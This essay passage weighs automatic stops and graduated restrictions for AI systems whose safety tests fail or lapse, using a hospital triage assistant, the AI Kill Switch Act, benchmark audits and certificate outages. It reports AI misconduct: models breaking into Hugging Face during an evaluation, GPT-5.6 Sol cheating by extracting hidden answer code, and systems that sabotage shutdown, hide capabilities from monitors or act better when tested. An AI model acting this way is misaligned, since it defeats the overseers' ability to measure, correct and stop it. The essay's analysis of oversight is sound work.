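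Small changes can also add up without triggering a new test. If the hospital's nurse manager adds one line to the prompt every week and everyone calls each line a patch, evidence for which the prompt is classed as "relevant" never needs a new test, even after a year. Srivastava acknowledges that R-BED doesn't model this accumulation and suggests that organisations set a limit on it. The hospital's hash rule has the opposite fault, since a single new line cancels all ten checks.

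Srivastava, an independent researcher, lists seven untested hypotheses about R-BED, including that trained reviewers would agree on the status of the same evidence and that teams could afford to keep the records.

### Permission that shrinks and recovers

ACCA, short for assurance-conditioned continuous authorization, makes the restriction automatic. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, describes software that recalculates what an agent may do whenever something relevant changes:

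1. The agent's owner sets a ceiling that its permission can never exceed.
2. The software selects the evidence that is both valid, meaning authentic and unexpired, and applicable to present conditions.
3. It works out which claims about the agent that evidence still supports.
4. A written policy turns those claims into the agent's current permission, which may be anywhere below the ceiling.
5. If the permission changes, its version number goes up by one. Every approved action carries the version number under which the software approved it, and the enforcement point rejects an action with an old number.

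The distinction in step 2 would help the hospital when the children's clinic opens. The assistant's pass from last week is still valid, but it doesn't apply to children, because the tests contained only adults' messages. The assistant could keep sorting adults' messages while nurses read the children's. A rule based only on dates would let it sort both groups' messages.

Shajari, also an independent researcher, built a prototype in which an agent trades shares through a simulated broker. In one test, the agent stayed the same, but the market moved outside the conditions under which it had been evaluated.

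| Market | Permission version | Largest order | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1 | $10,000 | Place live orders by itself |
| Outside tested conditions | 2 | $1,000 | Propose practice orders for a person to approve |
| Normal again | 3 | $10,000 | Place live orders by itself |

The owner's ceiling stayed at $30,000 throughout. In another test, the software approved an order under version 1, but the permission then shrank, and the enforcement point rejected the order before it reached the simulated broker. As a control, Shajari changed the colour theme of the agent's dashboard, and the permission stayed the same.

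Rejecting old approvals closes a gap in the hospital's stepped restrictions. Suppose the assistant gets approval at 11:58 p.m. on day 14 to cancel an appointment, but the request waits in a queue until 12:05 a.m. If the assistant lost its permission to cancel appointments at midnight, the old approval shouldn't count. But the hospital should treat moving an appointment as one action, because if the permission changed between the cancellation and the new booking, a strict check would block the booking and leave the patient without an appointment.

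The tests show that the prototype follows its rules in the scenarios Shajari chose, but not that it prevents harm or would work outside trading. The system rejects an old approval only if it detects the change that made the approval outdated. Once an outside broker has irrevocably accepted an order, issuing a new version number can't cancel it.

The outcome also depends on the policy. When Shajari gave the software a more risk-tolerant policy, the same market change left the agent trading live with a $5,000 limit. A hospital in a hurry could write a policy under which a lapse changes almost nothing, and the software would apply it correctly.

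### The AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would write graduated responses into US law, but they would be triggered by a government order after an incident rather than by a test. Ted Lieu (Democrat, California) and Nathaniel Moran (Republican, Texas) introduced the bill on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face.

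The bill covers a company that offers an AI system to others if the computing power used to develop the system would cost more than $100 million at US cloud prices and the company earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous year. The Department of Homeland Security would update these definitions annually. The bill would not cover the hospital, because it only uses its assistant, but might cover the company that makes the underlying model.

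A covered company would have to remain able to stop the system from answering requests, end users' access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. It would also have to report serious incidents within 15 days. The department could issue an emergency order after deciding that one of these had occurred:

- the system, or someone else, sabotaged a lawful instruction to shut it down;
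- the system did something its developer or operator hadn't intended, and at least 10 people died or the economic damage reached $100 million;
- the system hid a capability, an intention or an action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- the system escaped control, for example by changing its own safety restrictions.

The order would have to be proportionate to the nature and urgency of the incident. Anadolu explains that officials could begin by limiting access or disabling one capability before ordering a full shutdown. In the version of the bill that Lieu posted, the department must consider rules requiring companies to be able to slow a system down, disable a capability, or move dependent services to a backup or an earlier version. It doesn't have to adopt any of these requirements, and the bill doesn't list a return to an earlier version among the actions that an emergency order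 may include.

A company could ask the department to reconsider an order within 48 hours, but it would have to obey in the meantime. If the department didn't answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days. Fines would reach $2 million a day for breaking the bill's general requirements and $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. At the higher rate, a company that earned $500 million a year from its system would owe a full year's earnings from it after 25 days of defiance.

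The department couldn't issue an emergency order just because a company had skipped every safety evaluation for a year. Most failed tests wouldn't justify one either, because the bill excludes whatever happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". (Red-teaming means attacking a system deliberately to find its weaknesses.) The department would have to consider graduated measures if there were evidence of a credible risk. A failed test could perhaps be such evidence, but the bill doesn't name it as a trigger.

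That exclusion might even cover the breach that led to the bill. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the attack on Hugging Face began during an internal evaluation and involved an unreleased OpenAI model. On 26 November 2026, it reported that the bill, H.R. 9917, was in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, whom House Democrats had just elected as their caucus chair, wants Congress to pass it before the session ends in early January.

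### The dispute over the bill

The bill's sponsors argue that companies may be unable to stop their own systems in an emergency. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, says no law guarantees that companies can do this, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Moran says AI should keep advancing as long as people can still control it. In August, after further reports of AI agents breaking into companies, Congressman Ted Lieu (2026) said the attacks made it urgent to pass the bill this year.

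Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, gives the opposing case in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026). He thinks the government is "very unlikely" to be able to use a kill switch immediately when an AI system attacks someone's computers. He expects companies to do only what the rules require, which would create "a sort of false baseline of safety" instead of leading them to compete on safety. American developers could also fall behind Chinese ones that US law doesn't reach. He considers a government switch for an information technology extremely dangerous if officials abuse it, and sees a risk to free speech.

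Thierer is probably right about speed. Before ordering anything, the department must decide that an incident has occurred and consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. An order would probably have come too late to help Knight Capital, whose losses built up in 45 minutes. But Steinhauser's point is about the company's own ability to stop its system without waiting for an order. Someone could accept both arguments and support requiring a switch while opposing the government's power to order its use.

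Thierer's comparison with drones is less convincing. He says years of approvals held back the American drone industry while China took over the market. The bill doesn't require approval before a company releases a system, so it would be much less likely to cause that kind of delay, although the cost of complying could still put American companies at some disadvantage.

The risk of abuse deserves more weight. A loss of control includes a system pursuing any goal that its developer or operator didn't intend, which could be a serious emergency or a fairly ordinary fault. The department must act proportionately and report to Congress, and a company can go to court, but the company would have to obey a mistaken order while it appealed. A stop triggered by a missed test is harder to abuse in this way, because officials can't declare a test overdue when it isn't.

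The bill shows that legislators take graduated responses seriously, but it doesn't provide for checking beforehand that they work. It requires companies to maintain a shutdown capability without itself requiring regular tests, so a company might first discover a fault in the switch during an emergency.

### More states to test, and restrictions that last

Every restriction creates another configuration of the assistant that might go wrong. Suppose the hospital can turn three tasks on or off: ranking adults' messages, ranking children's messages and moving appointments. If it can also require nurses' approval and choose between two versions of the assistant, there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 32 configurations. All three tasks are off in four of them, which leaves 28 to test.

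The hospital's enforcement rule makes it harder to restrict the assistant in steps. Disconnecting the appointment book changes the list of tools and therefore the hash, so the restricted assistant has no test record. Under the rule, it would be treated as lapsed and stopped. The hospital could instead block cancellations in the appointment system and leave the assistant unchanged, but then the assistant might tell a patient that it had moved an appointment when it hadn't.

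Srivastava accepts the principle behind this objection. In R-BED, adding human review or removing a permission creates a new claim about how the system behaves, and that claim needs its own evidence. A practical solution is to allow very few restricted states. The hospital might test only two, one that requires nurses' approval and one without access to appointments, and switch the system off when neither fits. This keeps the number of tests manageable, but some faults will get a harsher response than they need.

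The hospital must also be able to enforce each restriction. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department restricted foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models. Roll Call reports that Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone until the department lifted the controls later that month. The hospital could have similar trouble identifying children's messages if parents write from their own accounts. A trial run of each step would reveal this problem before anyone had to rely on that step.

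An earlier version may also be untested, so it needs its own up-to-date passing result. The hospital can test it every week alongside the version in use until the vendor retires the old model. After that, the hospital should remove the step of reverting to the earlier version from the ladder.

The hardest objection to answer is that a temporary restriction can become permanent. On day 15, the staff agree that nurses will confirm the assistant's rankings until someone repairs the test server. Messages still get handled, patients don't complain, and the repair becomes less urgent. Three months later, the nurses are still confirming rankings, faster and less carefully than at the start, and nobody has tested the assistant. Switching the assistant off would have been inconvenient enough that someone would have repaired the server.

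R-BED deals with this by requiring an end date for every Restrict and for every exception to its rules. But none of the eight rules limits how often an approver can renew a Restrict, so a manager could sign another 30 days every month. Shajari's tests don't address this problem either, because the simulated market returned to normal as planned and the agent got its permission back.

The hospital's stepped restrictions are stricter because nurses' approval can replace a missing test for only seven days, after which the assistant stops, on day 22. Without that stop, the staff would have little reason to leave the restricted state. Restricting a system in steps therefore still requires an automatic stop, but a week later than under the original rule.

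## Can test results carry the decision?

Whether the hospital stops its assistant at once or in steps, it relies on the same ten checks, which can pass a faulty assistant or fail a sound one. A person who sees an odd result can ask what went wrong with the test, but an automatic stop acts on the result as it stands, so any error in the checks becomes an error in the decision.

### A perfect score on 29 messages

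Suppose the chest-pain check contains 29 test messages and the assistant ranks every one as urgent. It could still miss some patients with chest pain. If it misses a fraction p of such messages, its chance of getting n in a row right is (1 − p)^n. By convention, statisticians rule out any failure rate that would produce such a clean result less than 5% of the time. The highest rate that remains is the 95% upper bound:

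(1 − p)^n = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n

With 29 messages, the bound is just under 10%, so even a perfect score doesn't rule out an assistant that misses nearly one chest-pain message in ten. Srivastava gives the number of failure-free trials needed to establish each of three limits. The last column below shows what each limit would mean for the hospital if the same miss rate applied to all 24 of its urgent messages a day.

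| Highest acceptable miss rate | Clean trials needed | Urgent messages missed in a year at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 876 |
| 1% | 299 | 88 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 9 |

These numbers apply only if there are no misses. If the hospital allows one miss, it needs 46 messages instead of 29 to support the 10% limit. Srivastava wants organisations to set the limit before the test, according to the risk they can accept. Otherwise, a team with 29 clean trials could decide afterwards that 10% was good enough.

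The formula also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble what patients write. If someone rewords a single message 299 times, a result with no failures mostly shows that the assistant can handle that one message. Writing and labeling 2,995 varied messages would take a clinician about 100 hours at two minutes each.

The hospital could spread the work by testing the assistant on 300 new messages a week and adding up the results. After ten clean weeks it would have 3,000 clean trials, enough for the 0.1% limit, but only if the assistant stayed the same throughout. If a fault appeared last week, only the latest 300 trials could have revealed it. A pass is supposed to establish how the assistant performs now, and the combined results are much weaker evidence of that than of how it performed in earlier weeks.

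### Ending a test early

AISI has tried to reduce the cost of large tests by ending them once the result is precise enough. Pilditch (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, describes the institute's free software for this, called optstop:

1. The software runs a batch of trials and estimates how often the model succeeds.
2. It calculates a credible interval, a range that should contain the true success rate with a stated probability, normally 97%.
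3. It stops if the interval is narrower than a width chosen in advance, such as five percentage points, or if more trials have almost ceased to narrow it.
4. Otherwise it continues, up to the number of trials originally planned.

Pilditch tried this in nine settings, using three kinds of scoring and three levels of performance, with about 2,000 planned trials in each. The software let every test run to the end and recorded where it would have stopped. Stopping there would have saved between 57% and 97% of the trials and changed the scores by an average of 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1.

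Stopping a test early risks missing a rare but important event. AISI's *Optimal stopping*, which describes the optstop software, explains that one rare success can be the whole point of a test, for instance if the model is trying to do something dangerous. When the estimated success rate falls below 1%, optstop therefore treats the interval as five times its actual width, which delays the stop.

This safeguard would protect the hospital only if the hospital scored each of the assistant's mistakes as a "success". In a test of dangerous capabilities, the rare event is a success, but for the assistant it is a mistake. An assistant that ranks 99.5% of messages correctly has a high score, so the extra caution wouldn't apply, and the software might stop before the first mistake.

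A narrow interval can also miss the true value. In one of Pilditch's simulations, intervals that should have contained the true value 94% of the time did so only about 80% of the time.

The hospital needs to know whether the assistant is good enough to run, which doesn't require a precise score. Pilditch distinguishes stopping when an estimate is precise from stopping when there is enough evidence to choose between two options. The statistician Abraham Wald pioneered the second approach for quality control. If the hospital allows no misses in 299 messages, it can end the run at the first miss. An assistant that misses 10% of messages would fail after ten messages on average. But a sound assistant has to get through all 299 before it passes, so stopping early saves little testing in an ordinary week.

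### Five false stops a year

Now suppose that each of the ten checks has a 1% chance of failing a sound assistant, because its answers vary a little from run to run, and that the checks are independent. The assistant has to pass all ten:

chance of failing a sound assistant = 1 − 0.99^10 = 9.6% a run

false stops = 0.096 × 52 weekly runs = about 5 a year

The earlier figure of 5% for a whole run would correspond to about 0.5% per check. A rate of 1% per check would nearly double the number of false stops, but nobody would notice the difference between the two rates without hundreds of runs.

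Real faults are rarer. If the assistant develops two a year and a run catches each with 90% probability, the hospital gets 1.8 justified stops a year. The share of failed runs that reflect a real fault is:

1.8 / (1.8 + 4.97) = 27%

Nearly three in four stops would be false alarms. These would harm patients, and staff would soon learn to expect them and sign waivers.

The hospital can improve on this by repeating a failed check straight away with new messages, and stopping the assistant only if the same check fails again. A sound assistant then has to be unlucky twice on the same check:

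false stops = 10 checks × 0.01² × 52 runs = 0.052 a year, or one in about 19 years

A real fault also has to show up twice, so detection falls from 90% to 81% (0.9 × 0.9), or 1.62 justified stops a year. But with only 0.052 false stops a year, 97% of stops now reflect a real fault (1.62 / (1.62 + 0.052)).

Requiring the same check to fail both times reduces false stops. If the hospital instead reruns all ten checks and stops the assistant when any of them fails, it would have 0.096² × 52 false stops a year, or about one every two years.

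| Rule | False stops a year | Justified stops a year | Share of stops that are justified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop on any failure | 5.0 | 1.8 | 27% |
| Rerun all ten, stop if any check fails again | 0.48 | 1.62 | 77% |
| Repeat the failed check, stop if it fails again | 0.052 | 1.62 | 97% |

The main effect of the lower detection rate is delay, because a later run may catch a fault that this week's run misses. If the results from different weeks are independent, the chance that a fault gets through two weekly runs rises from 1% to 3.6%. A faulty assistant sorts another 2,100 messages in each extra week. Accepting that delay seems reasonable to avoid five false stops a year, especially if nurses confirm the assistant's rankings during the repeat test.

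But the improvement depends on the two results being independent, and they aren't if the grader is broken. The grader is whatever decides that an answer is wrong, such as an answer key or a second AI model. Suppose the key mistakenly lists a message about a pulled muscle as urgent. A sound assistant ranks it as routine and fails, and it will fail again every time the hospital repeats the test with the uncorrected key.

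Srivastava gives a bound for such cases. If two failures have probabilities a and b, and nobody knows how they are related, the chance that both happen can be anything up to the smaller of the two. If a test and its repeat each have a 1% chance of a false alarm, the chance that both give one is between zero and 1%. It would be 0.01% if the false alarms were independent, but if it is 1%, repeating the test prevents no false stops.

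A useful repeat of the test therefore changes whatever might have caused the failure. The hospital could use different messages and a different grader, or have a nurse read the answers that failed. A broken grader can also pass wrong answers, and the hospital wouldn't think to repeat those tests.

### Broken tests that experts had checked

Faulty graders are common, even in tests that experts have checked carefully. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems from real software projects. In each problem, a model has to fix a fault, and the fix has to pass tests the model can't see. OpenAI created the set in 2024 from 1,699 problems, each judged independently by three specialists.

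OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a later audit of 138 of those problems, which one of the company's models had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the problems. Some tests required details that the problem never mentioned. One rejected any fix without a function called "get_annotation", even if the fix worked. Others tested for features that the model hadn't been asked to build.

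The 59.4% applies to problems that were hard for a model, and the rate for the full set could be much lower. Even so, about 82 problems were flawed, which is at least 16% of the 500. OpenAI also found that every leading model it tested could reproduce parts of some problems or their original solutions, presumably because both were public and had ended up in the training data. Readers can't tell from a score alone whether it was lowered more by strict tests than it was raised by memorised solutions.

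OpenAI recommended switching to a newer set, SWE-bench Pro, and then withdrew that advice as well. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks are broken. A review by AI agents and a researcher found that 27.4% were broken, while a separate review by engineers found 34.1%. The reviews disagreed most about tests that check too little and so let incomplete work pass. This was the engineers' most common complaint for 9.4% of the tasks, compared with 4.1% in the other review.

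Over eight months, the best models' pass rate on those tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3%. If 30% of the tasks are broken, the models must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Lenient tests could explain some of those passes, and so could copying. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models, had already dropped the test because some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

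OpenAI has an interest in these findings, since a flawed test is a convenient explanation for its models' failures. But it also reported errors that make models look better than they are, and it had to retract its own recommendation.

Epoch AI, a research institute, had a similar experience with FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems that expert mathematicians wrote and vetted. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The June update corrected 135 problems and removed 12, or 42% of the original set in total, according to *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the new version shows a significant increase in AI's mathematical ability, which suggests that the errors had caused correct answers to be marked wrong.

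Audits tend to look for good work wrongly marked as a failure. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) covers 150 attempts by AI agents to operate a computer, all of which graders had marked as failures. It finds that graders wrongly fail good work often enough to matter. The audit of SWE-bench Verified also concentrated on problems that a model often failed. The hospital should worry more about wrong passes, because nurses will notice a wrong failure, while a wrong pass leaves a faulty assistant running. Audits can also contain errors. *Auditing the Audit* (2026), a case study of five safety benchmarks, describes errors in the auditing software that didn't show up in the reported numbers.

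### Three scores for one model

Even when the tasks are sound, the result can depend on how the testers count cheating. In June 2026, METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to estimate its time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR (2026) found that the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden code that gave the expected answer.

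| How METR counts attempts with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual practice | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | More than 270 hours | None given |

Under a rule that stops any model with a horizon above 24 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol would keep running if METR counted its cheating attempts as failures, but would stop if METR discarded them or accepted them as successes. Choosing the scoring method in advance would prevent an argument when the result came in, but it wouldn't make the horizon estimate right.

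METR didn't consider any of the three estimates robust. It still concluded that the model couldn't fully automate AI research, partly because of other test results from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. That was sensible, but it took judgement that can't be written into an automatic rule. A rule could still disregard a result that depends this much on how the test is scored. The model would then get no new pass, and its old one would expire on schedule.

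### What carries over to safety tests

SWE-bench, FrontierMath and METR's tasks measure what a model can do, while the hospital's checks measure whether the assistant does its job safely. Wrong answer keys, memorised items and cheating can affect both kinds of test, but the same mistake can have opposite effects. If a grader wrongly rejects a working cyberattack, the model looks less dangerous than it is and may pass, whereas wrongly rejecting a correct ranking at the hospital causes a false stop.

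Experts also disagree about the right answers on safety tests, a problem that is rare in mathematics. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) interviewed five developers of safety benchmarks for *Between Rigor and Reality*. One of them, who worked on mental health, said that even clinical psychiatrists struggled to identify harm in their own field, and that his team needed group discussions and several rounds of labelling to reach agreement. Li and colleagues also cite a review of 210 safety benchmarks, 94% of which disclosed uncertainty about their labels. Two of the hospital's nurses might well disagree about a message that mentions dizziness. Leaving out such messages would limit the hospital's test to easy cases, but if it keeps them, some failures will mean only that the assistant disagreed with one nurse.

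A badly chosen score can reward a useless system. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, examined a test called R-Judge, in which a model reads records of AI agents at work and decides whether each one is unsafe. The headline score combines how many unsafe records the model finds with how often it is right when it calls a record unsafe. If a fraction u of the records is unsafe, a model that always answers "unsafe" scores:

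2u / (1 + u) = 2 × 0.527 / 1.527 = 0.69

Five of the 21 real models scored lower, although they could all distinguish safe records from unsafe ones to some extent. The hospital would have the same problem if it tested only urgent messages, because an assistant that marked everything as urgent would get a perfect score. The nurses would then get 300 messages a day marked as urgent and couldn't tell which to answer first. At least one check has to include routine messages and count how many the assistant marks as urgent.

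Wang and colleagues also compared how three safety benchmarks ranked the same 18 models. The model that was best at not carrying out harmful tasks was the worst at recognising safe records as safe. The tests measure different things, so this disagreement doesn't show that any of them is wrong. But a rule that stops a model when its safety score falls below 0.7 could stop it under one test and leave it running under another.

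A single test can also mix several abilities. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) compared statistical models of how 81 AI models performed on HarmBench, which measures how often models refuse harmful requests. A statistical model that assumed separate abilities for direct requests, requests within a longer scenario and requests to copy protected text predicted unseen results better than any that assumed a single ability. An AI model's overall score could therefore hide a weakness in one of these areas. The hospital avoids part of this problem by requiring a pass on all ten checks. But if a check allows 5% misses, the assistant could still fail every patient who describes chest pain as "pressure", as long as such messages make up less than 5% of the test.

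On three other sets of harmful requests, Stewart and colleagues found average pass rates of 92% to 94%, too high to tell most models apart. High pass rates are less of a problem for a weekly check, which a sound assistant should pass nearly every time. But the check is useful only if a faulty assistant would fail it, and we can't tell that from a high pass rate alone.

### When the test becomes a target

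If a failed test switches off the assistant, the people who depend on it have a strong reason to raise the score, and improving the assistant may not be the easiest way to do that. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to become less reliable once people treat it as a target. A review for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre lists gaming and misaligned incentives among nine systemic problems with AI benchmarks, according to *EvalSafetyGap* (2026).

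The hospital wants some kinds of preparation for the test. If the vendor trains the assistant on more chest-pain messages and it then ranks patients' messages better, the test has served its purpose. But if an IT worker copied the test messages and their correct rankings into the prompt, the assistant would have to be tested again with the new prompt, and it would pass easily without patients being any safer.

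Developers' behavior gives the objection some support. Li and colleagues interviewed industry participants who based important decisions on their own attack tests, user logs and user feedback rather than on published benchmarks. Five interviews are too few to show how common this is. Still, it would be odd to make a hospital's service depend on the kind of score that these developers don't use for their own important decisions.

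The most obvious defence is to keep the test items hidden. Epoch AI has published only 12 FrontierMath problems and normally tests models on the rest. But OpenAI, which funded the project, has exclusive access to some of the problems. The hospital would have a similar difficulty if its vendor hosted the model, because every run would send the test messages to the vendor's computers. Hiding the items also doesn't stop a model from attacking the test itself, as GPT-5.6 Sol did when it extracted the hidden answer. Fewer people can spot mistakes in hidden items, so somebody independent has to check them.

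Rotating the test messages limits how much anyone can learn from old ones. Suppose the hospital has 3,000 messages and draws 300 at random each week. It will have used about 65% of them after ten weeks and more than 99% after a year, so it has to keep writing new ones. New messages also help the test keep up with changes in how patients write, but an unchanged assistant can fail because that week's set is harder. Reusing a few secret messages every week would help the hospital tell a harder test from a worse assistant. Li and colleagues note that the field has no established norms for when to revise or retire a benchmark, so the hospital would have to set its own rules.

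Outside testers have less reason to want a model to pass, but they need enough time and access to test it properly. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, report that Apollo Research, a testing organisation, and AISI each had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They argue that with more time, more information and deeper access, testers would miss fewer dangers and exaggerate fewer. Developers would have to accept some risk of leaks and spend staff time on supervision, but Charnock and colleagues think safeguards from other industries could keep both manageable.

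Testers also need the freedom to report a failure. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement that required OpenAI to approve its report. METR says OpenAI's review didn't change its conclusions, but it warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. If a test is binding, the outside tester should be able to officially record a failure without the vendor's approval.

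It also helps to claim less when a model passes a test. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) points out that developers often reason from "we couldn't get the model to do this" to "the model can't do anything dangerous". That inference assumes that the testers thought of every way the model could cause harm, that the test tasks are a good substitute for the real ones, and that the testers got the model to perform at its best. The paper argues that regulation should require developers to state and justify these assumptions, with outside experts reviewing them, and to halt development if the justification is inadequate. It also says that nobody can currently justify some of the assumptions for AI systems that act autonomously. Taken literally, the proposed rule could stop such a system even if it passed every test.

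The hospital can make a narrower claim, such as "On day 0, this configuration ranked 299 out of 299 adults' chest-pain messages as urgent." That is useful evidence, but it doesn't cover children, other symptoms or unforeseen faults. The narrower wording also makes it less tempting to treat a pass as proof that the assistant is safe.

None of these defences fully deals with a model that recognises when it is being tested and behaves better in tests than in ordinary use, since more trials would only make the misleading result more precise.

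### Testing the test

The hospital can test its own checks by planting faults. Someone outside the testing team could make 29 faulty versions of the assistant, for example by deleting the prompt's instruction about chest pain, connecting an older model or reversing two urgency levels. The hospital would then run the ten checks on each version. If they caught all 29, the formula from the chest-pain example would put the share of missed faults below about 10%, at least for faults of that kind. Collecting 29 real faults would take more than 14 years at two a year.

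It should also run the checks about 100 times on an assistant that clinicians have examined closely and believe to be sound. With the invented figures, it would expect about ten runs to fail. A nurse could read each failed answer to see whether the assistant or the grader was wrong. Repeating the failed checks would show whether the second result tends to be wrong for the same reason as the first.

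The results also have to match what happens to patients. Nurses already correct some of the assistant's rankings, so the hospital can compare those corrections with the weekly scores. If nurses make as many corrections after a good score as after a bad one, the checks measure something that matters little in practice. During the same months, the hospital could borrow AISI's practice of a trial run without consequences by leaving the assistant on and recording each time the automatic stop would have switched it off. Staff could then investigate how many of those stops would have been justified.

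The share of faults that the checks catch should affect the rule for a missed test as well as the rule for a failed one. As calculated earlier, a pass from checks that catch 90% of faults lowers the chance of a fault from 2% to about 0.2%. If the checks catch only 20%, a pass lowers it to just 1.7%. The hospital would lose very little assurance when such a pass expired on day 15, so it would have little reason to switch the assistant off. It should improve the checks before making the service depend on them.

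## Does the stop cause more harm than it prevents?

Even with ten good checks, the hospital's automatic stop can go wrong. It can switch off a working assistant because the test server was down, or leave a faulty one running because the stop mechanism was broken. Measures against one problem can make the other worse, so the hospital has to estimate how much harm each problem would do.

Digital certificates provide the closest record of systems that stop on a set date. A certificate is a small signed file that lets a program check that something, such as a bank's website or a piece of software, is genuine. It has an expiry date, after which programs should no longer accept it. Like the hospital's pass, a certificate can expire while the website or software still works.

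### Two outages caused by a date

At 4:30 a.m. on 6 December 2018, a certificate expired in the software that the British mobile operator O2 used to manage its customers' connections, and the software failed. According to Ofcom's *O2 network outage* (2019), the UK regulator's decision on the case, the outage lasted almost 23 hours and affected all 25 million of O2's direct customers. At times they couldn't use mobile data, make calls or receive messages. In a statement reproduced in TelecomTV's *Update on software issue impacting certain customers* (2018), Ericsson, which supplied the software, said that customers in several countries had the same problem.

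O2's emergency team started work within 20 minutes but took about 12 hours to find a repair. Engineers then restored service in stages to avoid overloading the network. Ericsson had written the certificate into the program itself, and nobody had warned O2 about it. O2's tests of new software weren't designed to find such a problem, so Ofcom concluded that the company had not broken its obligations. ITPro's *O2 outage* reports that O2 planned to seek tens of millions of pounds from Ericsson.

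Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, had an outage of its own five months later, although some of its staff knew the date in advance. On 3 May 2019, the certificate behind the signatures on Firefox add-ons (small programs that extend the browser) expired, and almost all add-ons stopped working for millions of people. Mozilla attributed the outage to its own error in *Technical Details on the Recent Firefox Add-on Outage* (2019). Saint-Andre and Miller (2019) report in *Firefox Add-On Outage Technical Report* that Mozilla had already generated a replacement certificate and planned to deploy it. The staff who ran the signing system thought Firefox ignored expiry dates. The browser staff knew that Firefox ignored the dates on individual add-ons' certificates, but they may not have realised that it still checked the date on the certificate used to sign them all. According to Mozilla's *Add-Ons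 Outage Post-Mortem Result* (2019), the test plan also never covered how the browser would behave on a future date.

The rushed repair caused another problem. Mozilla sent its first fix through a system that worked only for people who let the company collect data about their use of Firefox. Mozilla therefore gathered more data than usual, and lost some legitimate data when it deleted the excess.

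Both were false stops, since neither the phone network nor the add-ons had a fault that warranted switching them off. These cases don't show how often expiry dates do harm, because people rarely write reports about certificates that were renewed on time. But they show that a stop can last much longer when it takes the staff by surprise. The hospital's day 10 warning would help prevent that, and so would a rehearsal. Saint-Andre and Miller recommend setting the clocks forward on some test machines. The hospital could set the clock on a copy of the assistant to day 15 and check that the messages reach the nurses.

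### Shorter lifetimes and automatic renewal

Despite outages like these, the industry has decided to shorten the lives of website certificates. In CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025), certificate issuers and browser makers voted to cut the maximum lifetime from 398 days to 47. Twenty-five issuers and all four browser makers, including Mozilla, voted in favour, and five issuers abstained.

The maximum certificate lifetime fell to 200 days on 15 March 2026 and will fall to 100 days in March 2027 and 47 days in March 2029 (DigiCert, *How the 199 day limit affects reissues duplicates and renewals*). This schedule is now part of the industry's rules (CA/Browser Forum, 2026). DigiCert, a certificate issuer, makes its own certificates last one day less than each limit to avoid exceeding it by accident.

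The Forum's reasons closely match the case for an expiry date on the hospital's pass. A certificate describes who controlled a website when the issuer checked, and that description becomes less reliable with time. Issuers can revoke a bad certificate early, but they don't always do so promptly, and browsers can't always find out when they do. The ballot calls browsers' enforcement of expiry dates "incredibly reliable".

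Automation makes the shorter certificate lifetimes practical. When the nonprofit issuer Let's Encrypt started in 2015, it chose 90 days because that was short enough to encourage automatic renewal and long enough for people to renew by hand, according to its *Certificate Lifetime Rationale and Plans*. It now considers automation common enough for shorter lifetimes. Its *Decreasing Certificate Lifetimes to 45 Days* sets out a move to 45 days by February 2028 and recommends alerts for missed renewals.

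Let's Encrypt suggests renewing a certificate about two thirds of the way through its life. That means renewing a 90-day certificate on day 60, with 30 days of slack, and a 45-day certificate on day 30, with 15 days of slack. A server that still renewed every 60 days after moving to 45-day certificates would have no valid certificate for the last 15 days of each cycle. An organisation that shortens a validity period therefore also has to change its test schedule.

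This is partly reassuring for the hospital, because a weekly run that starts by itself is less likely to be forgotten than a yearly one done by hand, and staff notice quickly when it breaks. But website certificates are much easier to renew than test passes. The issuer only has to confirm that the applicant controls the site, which is usually quick and has a clear answer. Even if automation keeps the hospital's checks on schedule, their results can still be wrong.

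### When nobody can run the tests

The hospital's schedule depends on tests being safe to run, but some tests of advanced models are dangerous. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation. Anthropic then halted evaluations for safety reasons starting in July 2026, and OpenAI did the same in September.

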